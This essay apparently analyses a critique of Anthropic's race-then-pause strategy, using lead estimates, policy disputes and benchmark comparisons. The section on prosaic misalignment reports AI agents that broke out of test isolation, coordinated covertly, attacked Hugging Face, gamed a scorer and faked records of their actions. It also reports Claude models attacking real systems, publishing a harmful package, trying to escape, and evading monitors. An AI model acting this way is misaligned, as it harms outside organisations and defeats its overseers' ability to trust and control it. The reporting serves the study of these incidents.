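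Much of what critics cite is like the releases. Calvin's list of Anthropic's racing behaviour includes a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and AI that "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and began before the call for pacing. A company that hopes to influence the industry by leading it does need chips and money. The list also includes massive use of computing power to speed up AI research. That seems to me a better sign of racing, though I would not put much weight on it alone.

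Rivals and customers can't see that spending, so it does little to raise their standards. But a company may need it just to keep up.

Many safety measures also fit both readings. A company that planned to race and then pause would want more alignment staff, better-protected weights and slower rivals. The evidence that could distinguish the two readings is mostly about what Anthropic gives up and when.

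| Question | Race, then burn the lead | Stay at the frontier and slow everyone | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it spend its lead early? | No, it saves the lead for the end | Yes, if this improves safety or moves rivals | It delayed one pretraining run by at least six weeks |
| Does it accept binding limits on itself? | Not if they would stop it finishing first | Yes | Amodei wants a legal speed limit on self-improvement, but Calvin says a draft bill from Anthropic would have made it very hard for the executive branch to block models |
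| Would it settle for second place? | No | Yes, reluctantly | The "second place" remark points one way and Amodei's footnote the other |
| What ends a pause? | A rival catching up | Meeting a safety standard | Amodei says progress on safety and security will decide |

Amodei's statements on self-improvement are evidence against Anthropic following the later steps of CA23's plan. He calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI build its own successors without human intervention or understanding. He hasn't ruled out an intelligence explosion in which people check each generation, but he is asking for a law that would make one slower and harder.

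Amodei also lists choices that he says cost Anthropic money and helped safety, including backing the California AI safety law SB 53, delaying the Mythos model, filtering requests about biology very aggressively, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He thinks these far outweigh Calvin's examples. Mowshowitz agrees that they were costly, but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Refusing to sell to companies based in China fits a race between countries at least as well as an effort to slow everyone down. Delaying Mythos is better evidence for Amodei, because a company racing as fast as possible would want the revenue.

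### The six-week delay

Under Samuelson's test of revealed preference, a choice shows what someone prefers only if they could have chosen otherwise. Archimedes, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, questions whether Anthropic's delay meets that condition. Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on their later training anyway. If so, it gave up nothing by waiting until January, and the announcement was "safety-washing".

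Jacob Young replied that if Anthropic were using the public statement as cover for racing ahead, someone there would blow the whistle. RogerDearnaley pointed to the staff moves, which are harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. A company waiting for its next training run might lend people to safety work for six weeks, but moving senior leaders and reassigning staff indefinitely would be odd. Neither reply shows that Anthropic was ready to start the run in November. The embedded evaluators could settle that by checking whether it had reserved the chips and prepared the data.

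Even if the delay was real, its size is in dispute. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are so close together. If Anthropic is two months ahead, losing the full six weeks would remove about 70% of its lead. But in Lifland's model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 4% of a two-month lead, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues, so a late start to one training run needn't delay everything else by the same amount.

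Both figures may be right about different things. A six-week delay to its next product could hurt Anthropic's business a good deal but barely slow progress towards dangerous AI. The effect on progress matters more for CA23's reading, because a company racing for a much larger prize could accept losing three days, especially if it gained better security.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the delay. They had been trading for only eleven days, after a record offering that raised $81 billion. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors might have liked that the company looked careful. Still, the rise makes it hard to call the delay a great financial sacrifice.

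In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes a good unilateral pause. A company announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It moves the people involved to alignment and product work, and resumes training if the pause doesn't lead others to pause. Anthropic has moved people, but it has delayed only one pretraining run. It calls its actions a first step towards following the law it wants, so it does hope to set an example, but it hasn't tied its restart to what rivals such as OpenAI and Google do.

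The delay is closer to Bowman's rule in *The Checklist* than to burning the lead, because Amodei describes waiting until the safeguards are ready and then training the next model as usual. If Anthropic waits like this before each new generation, it will gradually use up its lead and have less left for the end. The delay can still be read as support for CA23, because Amodei says Anthropic's alignment and security weren't good enough for the next generation of models. That is close to saying that the company had reached the most capable AI it could control, which is when CA23 expects a pause.

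January should bring better evidence. If OpenAI releases a much stronger model in December and Anthropic starts training on schedule with few results from its alignment work, that would suggest that competition set the length of the delay. If Anthropic extends the delay while it is falling behind, CA23's reading will look much less plausible.

One commenter, Afterimage, doubts that Amodei would fake a pause now, because Anthropic would lose trust for a very small gain. Afterimage makes an exception for the last few months before superintelligence, when the gain from breaking a promise would be enormous. If that's right, honest behaviour in 2026, or in any early test, is weak evidence that Anthropic would really stop at the end, as CA23's plan requires.

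### Both races at once

RogerDearnaley doesn't see a contradiction between Anthropic's words and its actions. In this account, Anthropic thinks all the frontier companies should slow down, itself included, but it won't stop alone unless it thinks doom is inevitable. RogerDearnaley supposes that things have about an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic does them quickly and 60% if another company in the race does, which would make stopping alone a bad bet.

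The case for staying in the race depends on how much Anthropic's presence speeds up the whole field. Suppose Anthropic has a 40% chance of finishing first. If it races, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%, against 60% if it drops out. But if its presence speeds up the field enough to lower the 80% to 70% and the 60% to 50%, racing gives 58%, and dropping out becomes slightly better. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but he hasn't said by how much.

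Mowshowitz's reading of Part 2 depends on this admission. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence "in order to also race to the top", and this pushes its rivals to do both as well. Amodei wouldn't put it that way, since he admits that being ahead has a side effect, not that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence. But the reading explains more of the record than the idea that Anthropic chose one race over the other. A company running both races would release frontier models, buy enormous amounts of computing power, back costly safety rules, and agree to short delays without giving up its place near the front.

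Spreading Anthropic's best practices may be worth some acceleration if they are enough to make superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz thinks they are still "woefully inadequate", so rivals who copy them will reach superintelligence sooner and still not be safe. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, Anthropic could run the Race to the Top from second or joint first place.

Other critics agree with CA23 mainly about the racing. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked the company for pursuing AI that can build itself. The next day, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) argues that the company's conduct doesn't make sense even on its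 leaders' own view of the danger. So8res writes that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence because they expect to do it more safely than others has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. These critics may be right about the race, but that isn't evidence that Anthropic plans to pause at the end of it or attempt a pivotal act.

Anthropic might not have an endgame at all. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that the company's belief in its commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. People who are sure that they are the careful ones can sincerely see each new model and computing deal as good for the world. On this reading, Anthropic would keep releasing models and accept short delays that didn't threaten its position, and it could reach the most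 capable AI it can control without having decided what to do next.

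## What can be said for the strategy?

CA23 grants six points in the strategy's favour before criticizing it. The outline gives each point one sentence, so the fuller versions below draw on other writers and on what those sentences imply.

Some of the points support the plan, and others support only the existence of a company like Anthropic. If a point would still hold with Anthropic staying level with its rivals and never attempting a pivotal act, it is a reason to be glad that Anthropic exists, but not a reason to race, pause and gamble. The points about model behaviour, policy influence and rivals' safety practices mostly support only the company's existence.

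### Few other plans go all the way

CA23 writes that existential security is "very hard" and that the strategy is "one of the very few fully-laid-out plans" for reaching it. Most safety proposals, such as better tests for new models or stronger whistleblower laws, wouldn't stop the first careless company that builds a superintelligence. The strategy at least deals with this problem, since its last step is to stop that company.

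In *Against SURA*, Alexander supports this by arguing against what many critics want instead, which is to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). On this view, a careful company must stop even if the race goes on without it, and its safety-minded employees should quit. Alexander objects that this view includes no plan for what happens next, and thinks people are willing to ruin the fallback for little or no increase in the chance of a global pause.

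Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040* give a rough idea of when a campaign for a verified slowdown would do more good than harm. The estimated chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 72% under a verified slowdown and 40% if the leading company burns its lead. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a verified slowdown from zero to 10%, with burning the lead as the fallback. The overall chance of avoiding a takeover is then 0.1 × 72% + 0.9 × 40% = 43.2%, about three points better than the fallback alone. But if the campaign also makes careful companies fall behind, and the chance under the fallback drops below about 36.4%, the campaign has done more harm than good. If it adds only one point to the chance of a slowdown, a drop of about a third of a point under the fallback would cancel the benefit.

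Lifland has little confidence in the inputs, so the exact thresholds deserve little weight. Still, someone who thinks a treaty is unlikely can support working for one if that does little damage to the fallback.

But calling the plan "fully laid out" is generous. CA23 had to infer it from Anthropic's conduct, the company has never said what the pivotal act would be, and Bowman's *The Checklist* sets no tasks for its last chapter. The AI Futures Project's plan for a verified slowdown is at least as detailed. Anthropic's plan is unusual in that one company could carry it out without anyone else's agreement, which is as much a reason for worry as a point in its favour.

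### If misalignment risk is negligible

CA23's second point is that the strategy "might be optimal" if misalignment risk is negligible. If AI systems reliably did what their developers intended, the worst remaining dangers would come from people, such as terrorists who want to create a new disease or a dictator who wants to stay in power forever. Slowing down would then delay medical and economic benefits without making anyone much safer, and it would matter a great deal who got the most powerful systems first. In its paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic hopes that democracies can "secure a commanding lead" by that year and so avoid a neck-and-neck race with the Chinese Communist Party.

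If misalignment risk is negligible, however, half of CA23's plan is pointless. A company that thought the risk was negligible would have no reason to pause and use up its lead on alignment research. So this assumption supports the race and perhaps the pivotal act, but it supports the pause only as a precaution that requires little sacrifice.

The case for racing also depends on what counts as a negligible misalignment risk. Suppose that slowing down would halve the risk of a misalignment catastrophe but add three percentage points to the risk that an authoritarian state develops powerful AI first, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the misalignment risk is 2%, slowing down removes one point of risk and adds three, so racing is better. If it is 10%, slowing down removes five points and adds three, so slowing down is better. The break-even risk is 6%. The three-point figure is invented,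 but with any similar figure, slowing down becomes the better choice well before the misalignment risk looks high.

*Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* put the chance that aligning superintelligence requires a pause of ten years or more at 15%, compared with about 5% from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee. It conceded that anyone who sincerely believed the 5% figure would find it hard to weigh against the risk of catastrophic misuse, but suggested that Anthropic's staff may have biased reasons for an estimate that low.

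In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and said that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and personally put the chance above 10% within ten years. Asked about human extinction in a television interview that month, Amodei said the chance that things go wrong was "not all that high", a phrase So8res quotes as an evasion.

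All of these people describe a risk that is more than negligible. If Hubinger is right, CA23's condition is far from being met. Anthropic's own calls for a slower pace would also make little sense if its leaders thought the condition held.

### Distrust of present-day people

The third point is the strangest. "Modern-day humans are not that moral", CA23 writes, and this "plausibly motivates Anthropic accruing power".

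One argument for the strategy is that it would be good for Anthropic to have the power that a pivotal act requires. Earlier generations kept slaves with a clear conscience, and later ones may judge some present practice, perhaps factory farming, as harshly as we judge slavery. If the first superintelligence preserves the values of whoever controls it, handing it to today's governments could make today's moral mistakes permanent. A small group that understood this danger might do better by using its power to prevent disaster and then leaving the large questions open until people had thought about them for longer.

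CA23's word "motivates" could mean only that the point explains Anthropic's behaviour, not that it justifies it. Even that explanation has little direct evidence. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, compares the company's outlook to that of the Los Alamos physicists after the first nuclear test. Vendrov, who was at Anthropic about three years earlier, thinks the people who built the postwar institutions failed to arrange their own succession, and that "scared teenagers in tailored suits" are now in power. That is close to the attitude in CA23. But Vendrov subtitles the essay "an attempt to narrativize" and openly imagines the company's founding moment, so it is better evidence of a mood than of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

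Anthropic's public reasons are narrower. In its paper on 2028, the company worries about authoritarian governments, not the morals of people in general, and it trusts democracies enough to want them ahead in AI. In the reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei welcomes harsh criticism of Anthropic because "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society".

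The obvious problem with the argument is that Anthropic's employees are modern-day humans too. They would need some reason to think they are better than everyone else, or some procedure that corrected for their failings. Thompson's worry about a company that trusts its own good intentions applies fully here. If people's values are too immature for permanent decisions, the natural response is to postpone those decisions, which supports a long global pause at least as well as it supports one company acting alone.

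### Are Claude models better behaved?

CA23 says Anthropic's models are "obviously less prosaically misaligned than OpenAI's". Prosaic misalignment is bad behaviour already visible in today's models, such as cheating on tasks or ignoring limits. If CA23 is right, this would help the plan somewhat, because a model that cheats less would be a more trustworthy research assistant during the pause. But better-behaved models would be just as welcome from a company with no lead and no plans for a pivotal act.

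The best-documented evidence comes from the summer's accidents. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit software flaws. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

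Three researchers from Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days investigating at OpenAI, as Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

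Greenblatt, one of the three, summarized their findings. Within four hours the agents had a method of cheating that worked on every task. They wrongly feared that the automatic scorer would fail them if it detected the cheating, so they spent days working together on ways to make it look legitimate. The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents deliberately produced false records of what they had done, although the cases the investigators saw were easy-to-notice tests of the technique. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

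The investigation had serious limits. It covered one week, although OpenAI had said that its agents had used such message boards in training since May and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July. OpenAI's safeguards were outside its scope. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they couldn't run the internal model behind most of the activity because the company had restricted access to it. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and that model was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity in the incident, according to Greenblatt's summary.

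Anthropic did most of its own investigating. Its September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security exercises. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the incidents. It then searched roughly 481 million, using a simple filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. Anthropic examined three of them in depth by reading the models' reasoning, rerunning the models from chosen points with altered evidence, and looking at their internal activity.

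The results confirmed the convenient reasoning and recklessness that Anthropic had already reported in August. Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. While insisting that its surroundings were simulated, it published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. In reruns, it stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous proof that its surroundings were real. An internal research model stopped when it realized it was attacking a real target, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company and assumed it had permission.

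| | OpenAI's agents | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Main investigators | METR and Redwood Research, at OpenAI | Anthropic, with a METR investigation to follow |
| Agents involved | About 700 in the attack | One at a time, in seven runs |
| Route to the internet | Broke out of an isolated test environment | Used a connection left open by mistake |
| Coordination | Extensive | None |
| Concealment | Frequent attempts to fool the scorer | None found |

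OpenAI's agents look clearly worse in the table, but the Claude models worked alone and had no need to break out of anything. For a fairer comparison, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with a message board where other agents had left notes. None of the eight Claude production models tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

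That is the best evidence in CA23's favour, and it also suggests why Claude might behave better. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes undoing three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February after the model began gaming its rewards. In April, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as being broken or easy to cheat on. If cheating in training makes a model reckless elsewhere, this maintenance is an important part of alignment. Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings and that some runs accidentally trained on the models' chains of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning.

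However, Anthropic's assessment included no OpenAI models, so we don't know how they would have done in the same simulation. Its other results are bad for Claude. In a simulated security exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. The rates for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 31% and 33%. These figures are probably too high for ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly suspected a simulation. In a separate test of attempts to escape a restricted environment, Mythos 5.1 scored 0% and Mythos 5 scored 59%. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to escape, but its chart shows the older Sonnet 4.6 at 70%.

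The UK AI Security Institute's tests are harder to excuse, because the institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

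"Obviously" is therefore too strong. The Hugging Face attack was larger and far more organised than anything known to have involved Claude, and Anthropic's newest models seem to have improved. But most of the OpenAI activity came from one internal model that customers couldn't use, while the worst Claude incident involved a model that Anthropic had released to selected organisations. Someone choosing between the two companies' public products can't conclude much from the July incidents.

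Anthropic's pre-release tests also did not reveal how misaligned Mythos 5 was. One of the company's offline monitoring systems would probably have missed the incident too, because it accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. A company that wants to stop at the most capable AI it can control would depend on tests and monitors like these.

### Influence over policy

Commercial success is "extremely useful for policy influence", according to CA23. Politicians need to know what frontier models can do, and a company that builds the models has evidence that a think tank lacks. When that company supports a law, it is also harder to argue that nobody in the industry could comply. The company can pay for lobbyists, and politicians have a reason to take the lobbyists' calls if it has customers in many states and districts.

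California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is the best example. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing it when AI regulation was very unpopular and supporting it was politically dangerous. He also says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version. Anthropic was still well behind OpenAI in revenue at the time, so a company evidently doesn't have to be the market leader to influence a law.

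The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is less clear evidence. Amodei says it advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed 17 days earlier. He may have influenced it, but so may the Hugging Face attack, which thousands of people had read about by then, and the letter on pacing, which more than 1,100 AI company employees had signed. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. All six are enormous, which fits the idea that commercial success gives a company a place in policy discussions.

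Anthropic's influence is only good if the company asks for good things. In October, the press obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Critics objected to several parts of it, and Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, defended it publicly. Mowshowitz (2026) went through his defence line by line in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

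One objection was to preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Cimino said Anthropic would accept preemption only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that the draft left states free to act on matters such as child protection, whistleblowers and liability. Mowshowitz didn't think the standard was very strong, and concludes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

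Critics also thought the draft made it too hard to block a dangerous model. The Commerce Department, with support from an independent evaluator, would have had to persuade a federal court that the model had dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards. Cimino compared this to emergency powers over unsafe workplaces and chemicals, and argued that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible. Mowshowitz wants officials to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards, and thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of that.

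Another dispute was over how large a risk the law should cover. Anthropic had copied its threshold from California law, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An incident on the scale of Hugging Face could fall well below that threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the complaints about the threshold are valid and that such incidents have strengthened the case for lowering it. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it.

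About six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly agreed. The critics may have changed Anthropic's position, or the draft may always have been a compromise for a reluctant Congress, as Cimino suggested. Either way, the company's first proposal was weaker than what its chief executive now says is needed.

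In a more worrying example from Calvin's list, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents in which Claude attacked real organisations were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back, and its September assessment says it should have been more careful about what Claude believed. Legislators who trust Anthropic because it is successful and well informed will also be slower to notice when it is wrong about its own models.

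Trent is more cynical and thinks that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting companies already ahead. Pacing rules could have that effect, but Trent's theory doesn't easily explain SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers.

Policy influence is a good reason for a safety-minded company to be large and commercially successful, and it doesn't require a pivotal act. If Anthropic used its influence to get the speed limit on self-improvement that Amodei wants, the later steps of CA23's plan would be harder to carry out.

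### Rivals' safety practices

CA23's sixth point is that Anthropic has "probably counterfactually improved" some of its competitors' safety practices, meaning that those practices are probably better than they would have been without Anthropic. If OpenAI adopted a practice after Anthropic did, but would have adopted it anyway, Anthropic gets no credit for that change.

The order of events seems to favor Anthropic in at least one older case. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to its models' capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But the group now called METR had helped develop the idea, so it deserves some of the credit.

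Anthropic's newest candidate is embedded evaluators, the outsiders with employee-like access. The events of 2026 don't fit a simple story in which Anthropic led and others followed:

- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* says this prompted the review that found its own first three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. It encouraged other companies to carry out similar reviews.
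- In August OpenAI let the METR and Redwood researchers work on its premises. It had planned a two-day visit and invited them back twice when the data proved incomplete.
- In early September Anthropic announced an agreement with METR for an eight-week investigation, which the two could extend if both agreed. METR would get wide access to transcripts, and employees could share confidential information with it.
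- On 12 September Amodei proposed permanent embedded evaluators for every frontier company and committed Anthropic to having them. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX endorsed his essay within hours, according to Trent.
- By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and in December the six companies in the Accord promised to hire outside auditors.

OpenAI was first to bring in outside investigators after the summer's incidents, and Anthropic followed with a longer investigation that had broader access. Anthropic then committed to a permanent arrangement before any law required it. It is still unclear whether its rivals will do the same. Their leaders endorsed only a slower pace in general, and an auditor who visits to check a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works there every day.

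OpenAI also had its own strong reasons to accept more scrutiny after its agents broke into another company. Estimating Anthropic's effect requires guessing what the Accord would have contained if Amodei had never written his essay. I suspect outside audits would have come anyway, but the idea of employee-like access would have spread more slowly. If so, CA23's "probably" and "some" are about right.

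Rivals can copy weaker practices too. Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to supplement its Responsible Scaling Policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules on its internal use of models. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. A competitor that wanted looser rules could now cite Anthropic's example. Rules on internal use matter because that is where an intelligence explosion would begin.

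## How much of a lead would Anthropic have?

"Comments on Anthropic's Strategy" expects Anthropic to have less than one month of lead to use up when it reaches the most capable AI it can control (point 2.1.1 of the outline). It bases this forecast on the state of the race in late 2026, saying that "the current situation suggests" it. The forecast could be wrong if Anthropic is already further ahead than it looks, or if the lead changes before then.

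A month would be very little. In the earlier example, a 30-day lead left only two days for the pause.

### Why leads are hard to measure

Outsiders can compare only released models, but a company's lead depends on its best internal model. Suppose company A finishes a model on 1 January and tests it for three months before selling it, while company B finishes an equally good one on 1 February and starts selling it on 1 March. B appears to be a month ahead, even though A finished a month earlier. Both leading companies hold models back. Anthropic delayed Mythos, and most of the OpenAI activity in July's Hugging Face attack came from a model that customers couldn't use. A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research long before outsiders can test it.

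Benchmark scores are also an imperfect guide to how useful a model is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, gives several reasons. Benchmark designers often base the difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than on what people can do. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models specifically to score well on a benchmark.

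The measured lead also depends heavily on the choice of tests. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, launched a new version of its Intelligence Index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was 3 points behind the best closed model on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one.

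A single model's score can change by as much as the reported gap between two companies' models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on Epoch's index, two points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 23 October, Claude Fable 5.1 was at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

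Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was available by 17 November. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Fable 5.2 first of 74 models on the Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which puts it at about 62.

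Results differ on other tests. GDPx, a benchmark from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in the fields where the firm expects frontier AI to matter most, including alignment and recursive self-improvement. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on the benchmark, although they call the model bad at software engineering.

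Epoch also tests models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by hand to the standard it expects of employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met that standard, though Fable 5.2 was well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Measure | Tested by | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
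|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | 65 | About 62 |
| Interactive 3D design | Artificial Analysis | 1271 | 1318 |
| Robotics | Artificial Analysis | 75 | 79 |
| Epoch's benchmark index | Epoch AI | Roughly level | Roughly level |
| Epoch's hand-graded work | Hong | 82% | 65% |
| GDPx | Kan and colleagues | Behind | First |

A lead is a length of time, so these numbers need converting, which the Intelligence Index allows us to do roughly. GPT-6 Astra was already available on 23 October, so OpenAI took about 25 days or more to gain five points. If it took 25 days, OpenAI would need another 15 to gain the remaining three points at the same rate. It would then draw level on 2 December, 23 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and those 23 days would be Anthropic's lead. If the five points took 50 days, OpenAI would draw level on 17 December, and the lead would be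 38 days.

So Anthropic leads by roughly three to six weeks on this index, which could be just under or just over CA23's month. It has no lead on Epoch's index, and OpenAI is ahead on GDPx.

The hand-graded work is the best evidence that Anthropic is further ahead than this. In October, Hong and colleagues scored Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra equally, at 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the score of Anthropic's best model rose 17 points in the next round and that of OpenAI's didn't rise. The conversion then doesn't work, because OpenAI would never catch up if it gained nothing per month. OpenAI will presumably fix the problem, but these scores don't show how long that will take.

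The abilities that matter most for CA23's plan are those that speed up AI research, and several sources agree that GPT-6.2 Astra is weak in one of them. Artificial Analysis found it no better than GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judges it more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. However, GPT-6.2 Astra has the top score on a set of 70 scientific research tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer.

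A company with a slightly weaker but much cheaper model might also do research as quickly as one with the best model, especially if it is short of chips. Fable 5.2 at its highest setting costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes for an average task on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task, so the same budget pays for nearly seven times as many attempts.

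Amodei's "rarely more than a few months apart" is closer to a ceiling than an average, so it is consistent with CA23's estimate. The public evidence supports a lead of between zero and six weeks in November 2026. "Less than one month" is a reasonable guess within that range, but an unreleased model at either company could make it badly wrong.

### What a six-week pause does to a four-week lead

Suppose Anthropic has a lead of four weeks and pauses its capability work for six. If its rival continues at normal speed, the rival catches up after four weeks and is two weeks ahead when Anthropic restarts. If the rival slows to half speed, it makes only three weeks' worth of progress during the pause, and Anthropic is still a week ahead. For the two to be level when Anthropic restarts, the rival has to slow down by a third, so that it makes four weeks' worth of progress in six weeks.

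If AI triples the speed of research, the result depends on who has that AI. A rival that has it from the first day covers Anthropic's four-week lead in about nine days. In six weeks, the rival makes 18 weeks' worth of progress at the old speed and finishes 14 weeks' worth ahead of Anthropic.

It is more natural to assume that the rival gets AI this good only when it catches up with Anthropic. In that case, the rival spends four weeks catching up at normal speed and two weeks moving ahead at triple speed. Anthropic still restarts two weeks behind on the calendar, but the rival has made six weeks' worth of progress in those two weeks.

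| Rival's speed during the pause | Rival draws level after | When Anthropic restarts after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 weeks | Anthropic is 1 week's worth ahead |
| Two-thirds | 6 weeks | The two are level |
| Normal | 4 weeks | Anthropic is 2 weeks' worth behind |
| Normal, then triple once level | 4 weeks | Anthropic is 6 weeks' worth behind |
| Triple throughout | About 9 days | Anthropic is 14 weeks' worth behind |

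Overstaying a pause or misjudging the lead therefore becomes much more harmful as research speeds up. For example, a company might think it has a six-week lead when it has only four weeks.

The same arithmetic applies to whether the lead could grow before Anthropic pauses. Suppose Anthropic gets the AI that triples research speed and keeps going for four weeks. It makes 12 weeks' worth of progress, while its rival makes four and arrives where Anthropic started. The gap in capability triples, from four weeks' worth of progress to 12. But the rival now has AI that triples its speed too and can close the gap in four weeks if Anthropic then pauses, so Anthropic's lead in calendar time is still four weeks.

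So an intelligence explosion doesn't automatically give the leader more time to pause. Anthropic would gain time only if it got more out of its AI than its rivals did, perhaps by having more chips or using its models better. That could happen, and the change in Epoch's hand-graded scores between October and November shows how quickly companies' relative positions can change. Anthropic's position could also get worse. According to Mantell and Stewart, Gemini was closer to the top of Epoch's index in October than at any time since February.

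### OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's waiting period

OpenAI has already lost some time this year. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). If these pauses, about 25 days in total, had halted all of OpenAI's progress while Anthropic carried on, Anthropic would have gained most of CA23's month.

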